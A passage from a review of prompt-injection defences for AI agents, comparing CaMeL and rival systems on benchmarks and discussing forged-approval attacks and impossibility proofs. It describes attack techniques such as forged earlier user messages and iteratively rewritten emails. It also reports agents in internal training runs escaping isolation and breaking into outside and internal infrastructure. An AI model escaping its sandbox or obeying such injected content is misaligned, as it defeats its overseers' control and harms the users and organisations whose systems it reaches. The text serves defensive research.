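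Like the holes in Copilot's link filter, this was a specific mistake that engineers could fix. But the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that depend on a model to tell instructions from data. It offers no proof, and bases the conjecture on the record of broken defences, including the twelve that Nasr and colleagues bypassed.

Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov, Andreas Terzis and Florian Tramèr worked on both that study and CaMeL, which came out about six months earlier. The two results are consistent because CaMeL doesn't depend on its quarantined model resisting injections. Even if that model follows every injection it reads, the interpreter will still run only the program that the privileged model wrote.

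One objection to system-level defences is that a capable enough agent will find a way around the software that confines it. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs did this without an outside attacker directing them, though some of their usual safeguards were switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they all had access to a service that supplied software packages. They used it to communicate and to reach outside systems, then broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

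*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete isolation, because the shared service could make unchecked internet requests on the agents' behalf. That explanation is convincing, but it also shows that the approach is demanding. A reference monitor protects a system only if it covers every route out, so developers have to find those routes before their agents do.

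## What separation costs and whether any defence can be complete

An agent that fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside is hard to hijack, but it can't change the plan when it finds something it needs to act on. Several teams have tested CaMeL to measure this loss of flexibility. Other researchers argue that any design will involve some loss of this kind.

### How much CaMeL still gets done

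Garby and colleagues, who model agents mathematically in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They paired each task with nine injections and ran every pair three times on each of two models, with and without CaMeL's policies. Some runs didn't finish, so the attack figures below exclude them.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) ran 40 of AgentDojo's office tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, with one attack on each. None of the attacks worked, even without a defence, so the researchers had another model write subtler versions. Each new attack applied only under a certain condition, stayed on the subject of the user's task and tried to change the content of an action instead of adding another action. Such an attack might make an assistant report a $500 invoice as $50.

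Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a harder benchmark, *AgentDyn*, because an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks in advance. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code and everyday errands. Each requires the agent to revise its plan as it goes and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The team combined the tasks with injections to make 560 test cases.

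The table shows the results. The task figures for the subtler attacks come from runs under attack, and the others from runs without one.

| Test | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks | CaMeL without policies | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Banking tasks | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (37.5%) |
| Office tasks, subtler attacks | None | 17.5% | – |
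| Office tasks, subtler attacks | CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

In the banking test, the policies stopped the last few successful attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The attack figures probably understate how much the policies help, because the injections were static and about two-thirds of the pairs involved an attack that needed an action a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. Planning in advance was enough to stop nearly all of those attacks.

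The loss of utility doesn't seem unique to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks in which TypeGuard, another system that enforces data policies, completed 15 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's creators suggest asking users to confirm blocked actions, which would recover some tasks but bring back the problem of too many approval requests.

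Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which did much better. It completed between 31 and 36 of 48 banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Before any outside data arrives, its planning model can also declare that it will rely on a particular untrusted value. Both successful attacks exploited this option. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. With the option removed, Randori blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks.

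In the office test, CaMeL let through one attack in 40. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, let through three and still completed 90% of the tasks. This is weak evidence that PromptArmor offers a better trade-off, because the difference in security is only two cases and nobody had revised the attacks to beat PromptArmor. Many of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good before attacks were revised to beat them.

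### When the steps are in the data

CaMeL failed every open-ended task because of the limitation that Foerster and colleagues called fundamental. Its planner can write a program to pay a particular bill, but not one to carry out whatever instructions a file contains. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require planning that depends on what the agent finds, so that benchmark understates how much usefulness an agent would lose by planning ahead on less predictable work. All 60 of their own tasks require such planning, so CaMeL was almost certain to score zero. Neither benchmark measures how often people give agents tasks of this kind.

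CaMeL's planner sometimes tries to get round the problem in unsafe ways. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that the privileged model had fixed its plan before reading the file, as the design requires, but the plan was a program that could run whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, anyone who could alter the file controlled the agent, and this accounted for two of the five successful attacks.

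Open-ended requests weaken other defences too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that kept rewriting its injections, using only each one's success rate as feedback. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action instead of naming one. The researchers point out that people typically leave details to agents instead of spelling out every step.

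A system called DRIFT, which also starts with a plan but can approve changes to it along the way, recovers some of the lost work. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the open-ended tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. However, Li and colleagues tested it against a single well-known attack template, so it might do worse against an attacker who had studied the system.

### Screens and groups of agents

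An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen normally chooses each click after seeing what the last one did, so planning ahead seems a poor fit. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches for everything it expects might appear. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another checks a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

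Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the protected version completed 62 (57%) within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first. Reaching the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the successful attempt. That figure also doesn't reflect what the failed attempts may have done, which matters if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

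Attackers can also target the branches, as the advert disguised as a cookie notice showed. Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such tricks by having a second model check the first one's reading of the screen. Adverts with specially altered pixels still got through, even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their method of keeping instructions and data apart when one agent calls another. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the new method. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection.

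On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The new method lowered it by another 3.2 points. Most failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes one agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned different ones, and the agent that had made the request continued anyway.

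The two strongest models lost only 13.4 points with CaMeL, which suggests that better planners will lose less. But even an excellent planner can't predict what instructions a file will contain. Ilia Shumailov co-authored CaMeL and both extensions, so the extensions are less independent than the banking and open-ended tests.

### An attack without an instruction

All these designs try to keep untrusted instructions from controlling an agent. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that future attacks may not need instructions. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The mention of approval is a claim, not an instruction, and the assistant should act on it only if it is true. A system that ignores everything in the email will also ignore a genuine approval.

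They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which the sender shares it. An attacker can lie about any of these, and does so about the conditions by forging an approval.

To test detectors against such lies, the researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of PromptGuard had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors saw only the email, not what the user had allowed, so no detector could have judged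 reliably whether a reply was appropriate.

Training against injections didn't help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and Meta SecAlign, which is based on it, replied to 88%. But they also replied to 50% and 85% of the neutral emails. Most of the problem was therefore that the models sent replies the user hadn't asked for, and the false claims of authority raised the rates by only four and three percentage points.

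A stronger test used 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised the assistant to send anything. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the original emails got it to send a message in one scenario (0.67%). The researchers then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails. This copy knew the assistant's system prompt and had three separate runs at each scenario, with up to 15 attempts per run and feedback after every attempt. It succeeded in 145 scenarios (96.7%). The best emails also worked on other companies' models 63% to 93% of the time.

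The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one scenario, the assistant correctly attributed the original email's claim to an outsider, but treated the forged message as the user's own instruction.

The 96.7% figure counts an attack as successful if the assistant sent any unauthorised email, even a harmless confirmation. The system prompt also told the assistant to send messages without asking the user first, which many products would not do. Software with access to the user's sent mail could have checked whether the user ever wrote the quoted message.

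### Two worlds that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their argument with a short proof. Suppose that in one world the department head really approved the refund, and in another an attacker made the approval up. The assistant sees exactly the same thing in both worlds, including the results of any checks it has made. Let *p* be the probability that it pays when it sees this evidence. Since the evidence is the same, *p* must be the same too. It follows that:

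- the attack succeeds with probability *p*;
- the assistant refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A cautious assistant with *p* = 0.1 pays 10% of the forged requests but refuses 90% of the genuine ones. With *p* = 0.9, it pays 90% of the forged requests and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. Training can change *p*, but it can't lower both error rates at once.

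The assistant isn't necessarily wrong half the time, because genuine and forged requests may not be equally common. If 99 out of 100 such requests are genuine, the cautious assistant will refuse about 89 honest people to have a 90% chance of stopping one fraud. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fraud does and how much trouble a refusal causes.

The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. It also applies to a human clerk who has the same email and no way to check it, and to a fixed rule in a program like CaMeL's interpreter.

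It also applies only when the two worlds look the same, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that every system has such a pair. If the assistant could look up the approval in a finance database that the attacker can't alter, the worlds would look different, and it could pay one request and refuse the other. Asking the department head would work too, but would make the assistant somewhat less independent. The researchers expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents act with less supervision. That prediction is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

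### An impossibility proof about the model itself

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the way language models process text makes perfect prevention impossible. Their proof concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. It should make the same decision about a request whether the request is in plain English or in Base64, a common way of encoding text.

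The proof starts from the fact that a model initially represents a word with the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, so the model can't always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how different their representations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At *TV* = 0.98, even the best classifier would be wrong 1% of the time.

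Untrusted text also has to feed into the computation that produces the model's decisions, or the model couldn't answer questions about that text. Finally, an attacker can encode a request in endless ways and training can cover only some of them, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

This shows that training can't provide a guarantee. Pant and colleagues also conclude that the model must fail on some encoding, but that doesn't follow, because a model may handle an encoding correctly without having been trained on it. A model that refused every tool request would treat all encodings alike, although it would be useless. In the researchers' own small test, two models refused all five attacks, and only the wording of their answers changed.

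Semantic-faithful control also does not guarantee safety from prompt injection. A model would have it even if it followed every injected instruction, however encoded, or accepted every forged approval.

The theorem doesn't cover systems that enforce a separation between instructions and data, including those in which outside software, such as CaMeL's interpreter, decides whether to allow a tool call. Pant and colleagues also cite ASIDE, which marks data inside the model, as an early example of the separation they want. But many attacks succeeded against ASIDE, so marking data doesn't ensure that a model won't follow instructions in it. Pant and colleagues recommend assuming that injections will succeed and limiting the damage by restricting what the system can access.

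### Limiting authority when judgement fails

System-level defences limit what an agent can do whether it obeys an injection or believes a lie. Foerster and colleagues make this argument for their own design, even though their attacks on it succeeded. They argue that an attacker can trigger only actions already in the plan, and that diverting a complex task such as a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions. A user can also inspect the plan before it runs.

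In the refund example, software could allow payments only to bank accounts already on file and cap the monthly total. If the assistant accepted a forged approval, the company would lose a limited sum, and an outsider would struggle to collect it. The two-world proof still holds, because these limits would also delay some honest requests. An employee with a genuine approval and a new bank account, for example, would have to wait for someone to check the details.

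Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a similar combination, in which the model judges the context and a separate system layer checks claims against reliable records. Another of their experiments suggests why limits are better enforced in software than stated in a prompt. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task within the assistant's authority with a request, not approved by the user, to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases. When the prompt explicitly required the user's approval for outside messages, GPT-5.2 still did so in 12% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A mail program that enforced the same rule would have stopped the remaining 12% as well.
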